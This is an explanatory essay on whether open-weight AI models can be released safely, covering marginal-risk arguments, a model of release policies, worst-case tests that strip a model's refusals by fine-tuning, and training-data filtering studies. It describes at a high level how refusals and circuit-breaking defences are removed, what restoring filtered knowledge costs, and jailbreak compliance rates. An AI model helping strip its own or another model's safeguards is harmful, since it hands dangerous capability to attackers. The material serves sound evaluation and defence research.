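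The added risk from GLM-5.3 depends mainly on what it can do without safeguards that the open models people already had could not. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed to run code of its choice on any of the 41 tasks in July. But that result shows only that Kimi K3 was a limited threat, which lowers the baseline for judging GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 can do what Anthropic reported, and the strongest open models of July could not, then it added a lot of risk. Measuring how much would require testing GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on the same tasks.

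The best-known advocate on the other side is Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who made his case two months before Anthropic's report. In late July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open weights (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic didn't sign. A few days later, Huang wrote that attackers already have top AI and that defenders need strong AI too (Sina, *黄仁勋差点就把 OpenAI 喊成 ClosedAI 了*, 2026). He cited Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the break-in that summer. He and other technology leaders also warned that restricting open models could weaken cybersecurity and concentrate power in a few closed providers (The Straits Times, *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*, 2026).

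Like Anthropic, Nvidia has money at stake. It sells the chips that open models run on, and customers who pay less for models may have more to spend on chips.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change gave a different reason for openness. She considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for it, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Someone could accept all of Anthropic's findings and still support the release for this reason, because a marginal-risk assessment doesn't measure the benefits of openness.

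Huang's remark about attackers, by contrast, is a claim about the baseline. If every attacker already had an equally good model, GLM-5.3 would add nothing to the threat. That premise may be close to true for a state intelligence agency, but it is much less plausible for a small-time criminal who can't get past Anthropic's filters or steal a model.

### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

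Commey built a mathematical model of this difference. In it, a laboratory with an AI model useful for both attack and defence can keep the model hosted, give selected defenders a head start and then publish, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with almost none. Skilled attackers and defenders can both find substitutes for a withheld model, though defenders often need longer. Casual attackers mostly can't find substitutes.

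If the laboratory withholds the model, skilled attackers and defenders each obtain an adequate substitute at a random time, with constant rates of λ_S and λ_D per year. Commey's starting values of 0.95 and 0.70 give average waits of about 1.05 years for the attackers and 1.43 years for the defenders.

The main result is that withholding gives skilled attackers more time with such a model than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. A related formula gives what immediate release adds for each group by a later time t:

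added capability = q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to the group. The rest is the probability that the group would still have no substitute at that time. With q set to 1 for everyone and t to one year, release adds 0.39 for skilled attackers and 0.50 for defenders. Casual attackers, whose λ is close to zero, gain almost the full 1. Under these assumptions release does more for defenders than for skilled attackers, and most of all for the people who had no other way to get such a model.

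The first comparison reverses if defenders find substitutes quickly (λ_D = 1.5) and skilled attackers find them slowly (λ_S = 0.2). Release then adds 0.82 for the attackers and 0.22 for the defenders. Nobody has measured the real rates. AISI's figure of four to seven months is the time between the release dates of comparable models, not the time a particular criminal group or hospital needs to get one working.

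Commey also covers Huang's case, in which a hostile state already has an equally good model. Withholding then does nothing to the state, and release with safeguards is better if

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρΔI.

Here Δb is the yearly benefit to ordinary users, Δh is the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent each year, and Δm is the added misuse by casual attackers. ΔI is the one-time loss from an irreversible release, and ρ is the discount rate. So even if Huang is right about the strongest attackers, the conclusion depends on how much harm casual attackers would do.

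Commey compared all four policies by running the model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, hosting in 18.3% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. Commey chose the input ranges as illustrations, so these percentages aren't probabilities. Wider ranges raised the share for hosting to 32.3%, and narrower ones cut it to 7.7%.

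Publishing with safeguards does well even though the risk model assumes that skilled attackers can always remove them and so get the same help either way. With the starting values, the safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse but make the AI model 13% less useful to defenders. Removable safeguards are worth having if the misuse they deter outweighs the defensive work they obstruct and any other benefits lost. They can do more harm than good where casual misuse is rare.

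The weak point of Commey's model is that it holds the 62% constant. In practice, both the deterrence and the cost to defenders largely disappear once a stripped copy spreads. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, and ignoring one-time losses, a safeguard that lasts T years delivers a fraction 1 − e^(−0.35T) of the benefit the model assigns to a permanent one. That is about 3% if a stripped copy spreads after a month and 65% if it spreads after three years.

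## Testing a model with its safeguards removed before release

A developer that assumes somebody will remove its model's safeguards can remove them first and test what remains. This method is called worst-case testing.

Developers used to estimate a model's possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 did this. That refusal rate no longer applies once someone retrains the model.

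### From a stripped model to a decision

Testers first choose an attacker and an attack budget to assume. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers often leave these assumptions unstated, even though the assumptions can determine the result. Testers who assume that the attacker knows nothing about training language models have no reason to fine-tune the model, so they test only its refusals.

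The testers then remove the refusals and check that the model complies with dangerous requests and is otherwise as capable as before. A clumsy removal can damage the model or leave some refusals in place. Either would lower the score, and the developer could not use that lower score to judge what a more careful attacker could do.

A thorough test also tries to make the model better at the dangerous task by training it further and giving it tools, because an attacker who can retrain a model to comply can also train it to do the task better.

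Testing a model with its safeguards removed produces a score on a set of tasks. The developer can compare this score with a fixed threshold to judge absolute risk, and with the scores of models people can already download to judge marginal risk. If the score is well below the threshold and the model adds little to what existing models can do, the developer can publish the weights. If the score is above the threshold, the developer has to keep the weights private, find a safeguard that withstands tampering, or argue that the threshold no longer matters because equally dangerous models are already public.

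A high score is stronger evidence than a low one. Let s be the score the testers reached, and C the highest score that an attacker with the same budget could reach. The testers may have missed something, so

s ≤ C.

If the measured capability s is above the developer's threshold T, the model's actual capability C is too, and the model is too dangerous by the developer's own standard. If s is below T, C could still be above it. A pass is therefore convincing only if the margin, T − s, is larger than the capability the testers are likely to have missed.

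### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published a test of this kind alongside gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, also covers AI self-improvement. The team did not test for this because it judged gpt-oss to be far from a high level of this capability and thought a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

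OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own most effective training methods.

The team easily reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further in biology and another in cybersecurity, with access to tools such as a web browser.

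The threshold was what OpenAI calls High. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating known biological threats. No benchmark measures that directly, so the team compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. A version of gpt-oss that did worse than o3 should therefore be below High too. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals. The team also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

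The biology version of gpt-oss did worse than o3 on three of four tests, but was generally the strongest of the open models:

| Test | What it covers | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is rarely written down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
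| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing faults in procedures that are not online | Lower | Significantly higher |

On Gryphon Free Response, the biology version beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. It did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically to do so. This weakness is more reassuring than the average score, because knowing facts about pathogens is of limited use to a novice who can't work out why an experiment failed.

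SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web access. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison. The evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang also gave feedback on the study. But OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself, so SecureBio's tests couldn't show whether another team would have made gpt-oss perform better.

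The cybersecurity training achieved little. The team trained the model on easier capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text, and kept professional-level ones for the final test. Its scores on that test rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the testers gave it hints.

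Most of the failures happened because the model misjudged how long things would take, mishandled its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with hacking. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker may be able to make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but they would be conspicuous on somebody else's live network.

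Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. They report that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, along with threat models and available safeguards.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added. OpenAI trained its own model to be as dangerous as possible, but with rival models it only got past their refusals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the rivals would probably have scored higher with the same training. A smaller comparison supports this view. Without a web browser, the original gpt-oss had an open rival at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

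The argument that gpt-oss was below High is weaker, because it relies on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3 and on mostly harmless test questions that stand in for dangerous work. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that evaluators should ask how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm, given what the person attempting it already has and still lacks. Scoring below o3 on an exam is only indirect evidence of how gpt-oss would change such a path.

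### Why switching off the filters is not enough

A test without service-layer guardrails, such as DeepSeek's December 2026 policy requires, can still leave a model's refusals in place.

The gpt-oss results show that a test with only the filters switched off can miss a lot. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero because the model itself refused to answer. A developer that had only switched off its filters would still have recorded a zero, even though the model could outscore experts. On the cybersecurity tests, the same developer would have missed almost nothing, because gpt-oss never refused those tasks.

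A test that turns off only a model's filters is most misleading when the model's refusals are strongest. Better refusal training lowers the test score and makes the model look safer, even if someone with the weights can remove the refusals as easily as before.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish safety results from both before and after they add safeguards. Companies and outside testers often report one or the other, but rarely both. For an open-weight model, the result with safeguards indicates what a casual user could get from the model, while the result without them comes closer to what a determined attacker could get. Testing without safeguards can still fall short of a worst-case test, because a model that has not yet had refusal training will answer dangerous questions, but nobody has tried to make it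 better at answering them.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines ran the same kind of test a year later on Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that it published on 15 July 2026. It tested "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse without its safeguards (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). It did the same for a smaller model released two weeks later (*Inkling-Small Model Card*, 2026).

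Thinking Machines explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published at the end of July 2026. The company considers both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. The model's safety depends on which harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is and what happens if somebody removes its guardrails. For readiness, the company considers whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers are building better defensive tools. A model that is too dangerous to publish today could therefore become acceptable later without any change to its weights.

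Thinking Machines ran tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, of general misuse, and of harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. It gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous scientific and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities.

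In the internal tests, both Inkling models performed similarly to other open-weight models. The company found them well below the frontier in the abilities relevant to loss of control, and concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models.

That conclusion is plausible, because Inkling was not the strongest open model available. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, it scored 63.8%, against 82.7% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But the benchmark doesn't measure dangerous abilities, and the model card gives no scores for the variants with suppressed refusals. The card also omits the attack budget, so readers can't judge how hard the testers tried. OpenAI's study was much more informative on both points.

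The card gives detailed scores for the model as shipped. On FORTRESS, a set of adversarial prompts where a higher score means safer answers, Inkling scored 78.0% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 36.0%. These scores are useful to a company choosing a model for its customers, but the developer can learn little from them about a skilled attacker, who could fine-tune either model. Thinking Machines advises users to add filters instead of relying on the model's refusals alone.

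The company also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, which a comparison of top scores can miss. For example, Inkling-Small scored slightly higher than Inkling on some programming tests, but a compressed version of it can run on a single high-end data-centre chip, while Inkling needs at least four.

### Widening access in steps

Thinking Machines wants to choose, at each step, the most open form of release that the evidence supports. The intermediate steps include monitored access to a hosted model, fine-tuning on the company's own machines, and early access for vetted defenders. The company acknowledges that defenders need capable models to prepare, but that each step that widens access also reaches more people who might misuse them. It also wants to move through the steps quickly enough that what defenders learn is still useful.

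In practice, the company has staged its releases briefly or not at all. It published Inkling's weights the day it announced the model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company previewed Inkling-Small the same day and planned to release its weights after testing. The company released those weights about two weeks later.

On 5 November, Thinking Machines offered a successor, Inkling 2 Small, for use and fine-tuning through its own service but kept the weights closed. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) said the weights would follow the next week, once outside safety testing was complete. The company was right to have the new model tested separately, but by naming the week of release before the results were in, it left itself little time to respond to a bad one.

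### Separating dangerous abilities from general ability

Worst-case testing would be much easier to pass if a developer could build a model that was strong in general but weak at dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines is studying whether filtering training data or making changes after training could achieve this, which it describes as an open research question. It is most hopeful where the danger depends on specialised knowledge, because a model might still be useful without that knowledge.

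Cybersecurity is harder, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, a call for proposals from August 2026, suggests fine-tuning a model towards defensive skills, such as detecting attacks and hardening systems, and measuring how much this helps attackers as well as defenders. If defenders gained far more, researchers would then have to find out whether the model lacked the offensive skills or was only suppressing them.

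Worst-case testing can show whether an ability is missing or only suppressed, because a little fine-tuning brings it back only if it was suppressed. For example, OpenAI tried to reduce the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but this had no clear effect on the model's biology scores once its refusals were gone.

### How much a pass is worth

The developer's results set only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI's test was fairly demanding for 2025, since few attackers had comparable training methods, but its data was weaker. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and didn't try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A state laboratory with its own biologists might have done better in biology,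 even with worse infrastructure.

A single test also covers only one budget. Thinking Machines notes in its call for proposals that studies like OpenAI's leave the relationship between an attacker's resources and the resulting risk poorly understood. Suppose a stripped model scores 48 after $1 million of further training. If it already scores 46 after $1,000, almost anyone can afford to make it nearly as dangerous. If it scores 15 after $1,000, the cost prevents most people from doing so. A developer that tests several budgets can distinguish these cases and see whether the score was still rising at the largest budget.

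The margin also has to allow for better tools after release. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which software that plans the work and hands out subtasks improved performance. It might partly make up for gpt-oss's poor handling of time and tools. If the threshold is 60, a model scores 48 and better tools add five points a year, the model crosses the threshold during the third year. Repeating the test as tools improve can warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model.

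If one model passes this test, a stronger successor may still fail it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with and without safeguards, at sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference in dangerous biochemical and cyber capabilities between the two versions grew with model size. A developer that uses the same refusal training on a larger model may see similar refusal rates even though the model's underlying dangerous capabilities have increased.

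The method becomes less useful as models improve, because fewer models will be acceptable with their safeguards removed. Less than three weeks before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that it treated as High in biology. Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by six months to a year. If that holds for biology, some open models probably reached a similar level by the summer of 2026. A new model could then add no risk beyond that of existing open models and still be above OpenAI's threshold. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended judging absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

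It is also becoming harder to show that a model is below a threshold. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. An open-weight developer in that position could not justify release by arguing that the model is safe without its safeguards. It would need a safeguard that survives fine-tuning, or a society better protected against the harm. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold, and that developers would then need new methods to stop people from training them for certain tasks.

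## What government institutes have found about lasting safeguards

Much of the public evidence on whether safeguards can survive fine-tuning comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and has mostly measured what open-weight models can do.

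AISI compares open and closed models partly to learn how long defenders have to prepare before dangerous abilities become available in open models, without the safeguards of closed ones. A lasting safeguard for open models would give defenders more time, but if a government wrongly believed that a safeguard would last, it would prepare too late.

### Training a model that never reads about biological threats

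*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) tested whether a model trained without text about a danger is harder to make dangerous. Seven of the ten authors worked at AISI, two of whom were also at the University of Oxford, and the other three worked at EleutherAI.

The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (short fragments of text). The models differed in whether and how the team had filtered their training data, so the team could attribute any difference in their knowledge of biological threats to the filtering. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison with a commercial model, because developers seldom publish a version trained on unfiltered data.

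The full filter worked in three steps:

1. The team used an existing language model to draw up a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few to raise concern and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, which the team had trained on about 198,000 examples, read the remaining documents and separated those about threats from ordinary biology.

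A word search, which takes little computing power, screened the documents first, so the classifier had to read only a small share of them. This used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. A developer would therefore have little reason to object to the computing power required, though it would also have to pay experts to label examples and check mistakes.

The team used these steps differently for the two main filtered models. For the stricter one, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase, which used more specialised text. For the other model, they filtered the main phase in the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Both filters removed many harmless biology documents, because the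 team would rather remove too much than miss something dangerous.

The team tested what the models had learned with questions that experts had written as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test.

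Filtering didn't measurably reduce the models' general ability, which O'Brien and colleagues tested with questions on everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and subjects other than biology. But none of these models was competitive with other open models of its size, and they acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. A company training a much stronger model would have to check again whether filtering reduces its general ability.

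### How the filter compared with other defences

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training had withstood.

The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal processing is scrambled when a harmful subject comes up. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering, somewhat better on the multiple-choice test and somewhat worse on the harder one. But fine-tuning on even harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of biological threats. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes could therefore remove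 a circuit-breaking defence without noticing.

Filtering did not perform best in every comparison. One kind of attack interfered with the model's internal processing without retraining it, and was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test. It failed on the harder test, so it may have improved the model's guessing rather than recovered any knowledge. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected better against several attacks than either did alone.

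The team also trained models on false information about biological threats, hoping this would make it harder to teach them the correct information later than filtering alone would. The approach failed, and training on the false documents often increased the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong text about biology made them better at handling biology questions.

### What 10,000 steps cost

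The University of Oxford (2025) overstated the result when it announced that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. O'Brien and colleagues were more careful, writing that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms because anybody who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

In a later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treated the same 10,000 steps as roughly the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo the filter. They estimated that one such run needs about ten hours on a data-centre chip, or $50 at current prices. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the text in the original training.

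Besides paying for computing power, the attacker needs suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues report that producing the research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts, and that dangerous material could be harder to assemble than the harmless substitutes used in this experiment. They did not establish how the quality of such a dataset affects the result.

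Suppose the text costs $20,000 and the computing $50. A filter that withstood ten times as many steps would raise the computing cost to $500, which adds only about 2% to the total. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how well the filter protects the model. Almost all the protection comes from the difficulty of getting the text, and it could disappear if somebody shared a suitable dataset. The next attacker would then need only $50 for computing, and could reuse the dataset on other filtered models.

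### When the user supplies the missing information

A filtered model can also use dangerous information it didn't learn in training if someone includes it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard on their own but trivial after reading a short scientific summary. The filtered models answered well when they were given the summary along with the question.

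Circuit breaking helped here because it interfered with the models' handling of the subject even when the supplied text contained the answer. But no defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. Each method makes up for the other's weaknesses only if the attacker doesn't combine the attacks.

How much this limit matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so a model that repeats its contents gives limited help. Casper and colleagues are less reassured. They say that experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field and that the same may be true of models, in which case filtering would still make a model worse at research. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

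The experiment used questions whose answers were in a single passage. Planning an experiment from several papers, or working out why an experiment failed, is much harder and closer to what a novice would need. A filtered model might do badly at these tasks even with a library available. Developers need to know whether it does, because many people now use models as agents that search for information themselves.

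A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing material when someone supplies it, which can be an advantage if the model is hosted. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted biologists access to a database of that material and give everyone else the model without it. An open-weight developer can't restrict access this way, since users can attach whatever documents they like.

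### Advice from the UK institute

On 29 August 2025, about two weeks after *Deep Ignorance* appeared, the UK AI Security Institute published its account of how to manage the risks of open-weight models. It rated methods of three kinds: changes to the model itself, tools released alongside it, and procedures such as audits and staged release. The ratings were the best guesses of the institute's safeguards researchers.

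The institute considered two methods especially important. Curating the training data reduces the risk of a release, and a full-access audit measures the risk that remains. In a full-access audit, testers can change the weights as well as send prompts, which lets them find out what a model does after fine-tuning. The institute called such worst-case testing a crucial step before an open-weight release.

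Data filtering and auditing work best together. An audit shows a developer how well its filter worked. A developer that audits without filtering may learn just before release that it has nothing to protect the model with, and would then have to retrain from scratch or keep the weights private. The institute lists keeping them private as a strong defence in its own right.

Users can switch off content filters released with a model, but the institute still sees some value in them for preventing accidents, stopping unskilled misuse and helping companies that want to build a safe product.

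It also recommends taking down a dangerous model even though existing copies will survive, because this slows further downloads. The developer can then publish a safer replacement, which may draw businesses away from the old version if it also offers better performance and support.

The institute published a checklist that developers could use to document how they had managed the risks of a release. It also warned that no available method could guarantee safety.

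### The filter on protein models

AISI studied data filtering again in October 2026, this time in protein language models. These models learn from proteins' amino acid sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text, and scientists use them to predict how proteins behave. Developers usually publish the weights and have relied on filtering as a safeguard. For example, they excluded data on certain viruses when training the open biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open.

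Seven of the study's twelve authors worked at AISI. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, using several filters on the training data. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

The filters made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, while performance on other proteins stayed nearly the same on two of the three tasks and sometimes improved slightly on the third. The effect also grew with model size. When the models were scaled up to 3 billion weights, the filtered model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered model's, compared with 99% as much for other proteins.

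That is encouraging for developers of large models, because the filter held back more of the unwanted ability as the models grew. But the protection was cheap to undo. The team fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered ones at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins. At the prices the study used, this cost:

| Weights in the model | Cost of restoring performance |
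|---|---|
| 150 million | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 |

Making the model 20 times larger multiplied the cost of restoring it by 30 to 80. If that trend continued, a model with 30 billion weights would cost roughly $700 to $2,400 to restore. This is a rough extrapolation from a few models, each trained only once, but it suggests that size alone wouldn't stop a small organisation. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

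The main difference from *Deep Ignorance* is the price of the data. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so an attacker doesn't need to pay experts to write or collect them. The study left out the cost of finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable for these models but would be a serious omission for a language model. A developer can't assume a filter will be equally durable in both kinds of model.

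The tests measured predictions about viral proteins, not whether anyone could use those predictions to cause harm, and no existing benchmark connects the two for this kind of model. The restored scores show that the filter failed to keep an ability out, but not how dangerous that ability was.

The models generally became good at predicting a virus family's proteins only after training on data from that family. Filtering could therefore become much harder to undo if governments or scientific databases restricted access to a small amount of especially dangerous data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard, so developers may have to control access to either the data or the models.

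AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate a biological tool from limited public information. If they can, a developer that keeps its weights private but publishes its methods may not keep the tool from others for long.

### Sixteen open problems

*Open Technical Problems*, by Casper and colleagues, covers a wider range of methods than AISI's experiments. Four of its 22 authors (Andrew Strait, Robert Kirk, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal) list AISI as an affiliation, and none of the others lists a government body. Casper was at AISI for *Deep Ignorance* but lists the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on this paper. It appeared in an academic journal in March 2026, so it is research with government participants and not official guidance.

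It divides 16 unsolved problems among five stages in a model's life. These are some of the questions that matter most for release:

| Stage | Unsolved question |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which dangerous abilities can filtering prevent? |
| Training | Can a defence survive outside testing without damaging the model? |
| Evaluation | Which changes must testers try to find the worst case? |
| Deployment | Can a developer give partial access without exposing the whole model? |
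| Monitoring | Can outsiders trace altered copies or check how a developer trained a model? |

The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. Filtering has worked when researchers removed a whole field of science or engineering, but less well for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. It didn't work for gpt-oss, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily say why. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much effort they put into filtering it. Without this information, a developer can't tell whether another developer's results apply to its own model.

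A model might also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones, since researchers have found that language models can combine information scattered across their training data. Researchers don't know how often this happens with realistic filters, or whether larger models need stricter filters. A filter that worked on a model with 6.9 billion weights may therefore be less effective on one with hundreds of billions.

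Researchers who propose a defence applied during training often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other teams test these defences, even the best withstand only several hundred training steps. The original researchers may have tried fewer or less effective attacks than the later teams. A developer should therefore give much more weight to a defence that an independent team has tried to break. Defences that last longer also tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

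*Deep Ignorance* deserves some of the same caution, because the people who built its filter also ran the attacks. They trained the models for longer than earlier studies had, but acknowledged that other attacks would probably recover more of the filtered knowledge. The 10,000-step figure comes from one set of conditions, and another team might need fewer steps.

Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models didn't mention tampering tests. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Thinking Machines has since reported a fine-tuning study of Inkling. If most developers don't test this way, a company can choose a superficial safeguard that looks good in ordinary tests, and buyers and regulators can't easily tell that it's superficial.

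Researchers also have no agreed unit for reporting results. They count training steps, tokens, computing power or effort, and two defences can rank differently depending on the unit. A defence might withstand many training steps on poor data but few on good data. Published results would be easier to compare if researchers always stated the full attack budget, including the cost of obtaining the data.

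Casper and colleagues also consider tying a model to secure hardware, so it runs only on approved chips. This could let a developer widen access without publishing ordinary weights. But the chips would be expensive and specialised, and it is unclear whether the method would be practical in a market where people constantly modify and share models.

The monitoring stage includes proof of training, cryptographic methods that could let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing everything about the process. If these methods became practical for large models, an outsider could check that a company had used the filtered data it described. The methods wouldn't show that the filter had removed the right material, so somebody would still have to test the model.

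### What the American institute tests

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, mostly of their abilities and their safeguards as shipped. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. This difference is large for anyone who uses the models through a hosted service, but it gives little evidence of how long either group's refusals would survive fine-tuning.

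After Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI tested the model on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found that the model was the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Such results help establish the baseline for marginal risk, but they can't show whether a safeguard will last.

CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI came out on 23 July 2026, when the model was available only as a hosted service and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the same 32-step simulated attack AISI had used in its own comparison, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

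The testers didn't report any fine-tuning. It would have shown little about the durability of Kimi K3's safeguards against hacking, because they didn't stop the model from attempting any of the attacks. A fine-tuning test could still have shown whether further training would make Kimi K3 better at hacking, or whether any safeguards it had against biological misuse could fail. The assessment covered only cyber capabilities.

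NIST has separately drafted guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), publishing a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. According to the guidance, once a model's weights are widely available, the developer has very few ways to withdraw the model or stop people from modifying it. The guidance is voluntary, so each developer still decides how much tampering a safeguard should withstand.

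### What has changed in release decisions

Research on data filtering has given developers a better argument for publishing weights. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some have cited filtering as a justification. This argument is strongest when the removed data is hard to find, the developer has tested the filter by fine-tuning the model, and an attacker would need the model to know the subject rather than just read about it. It is weak for a protein model if anyone can download the removed data.

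The institutes' influence on testing is harder to establish. AISI recommended worst-case fine-tuning tests in late August 2025, but OpenAI had published its test of gpt-oss earlier that month. Thinking Machines ran a similar test a year later, and may have been following OpenAI's example, AISI's advice or its own judgement.

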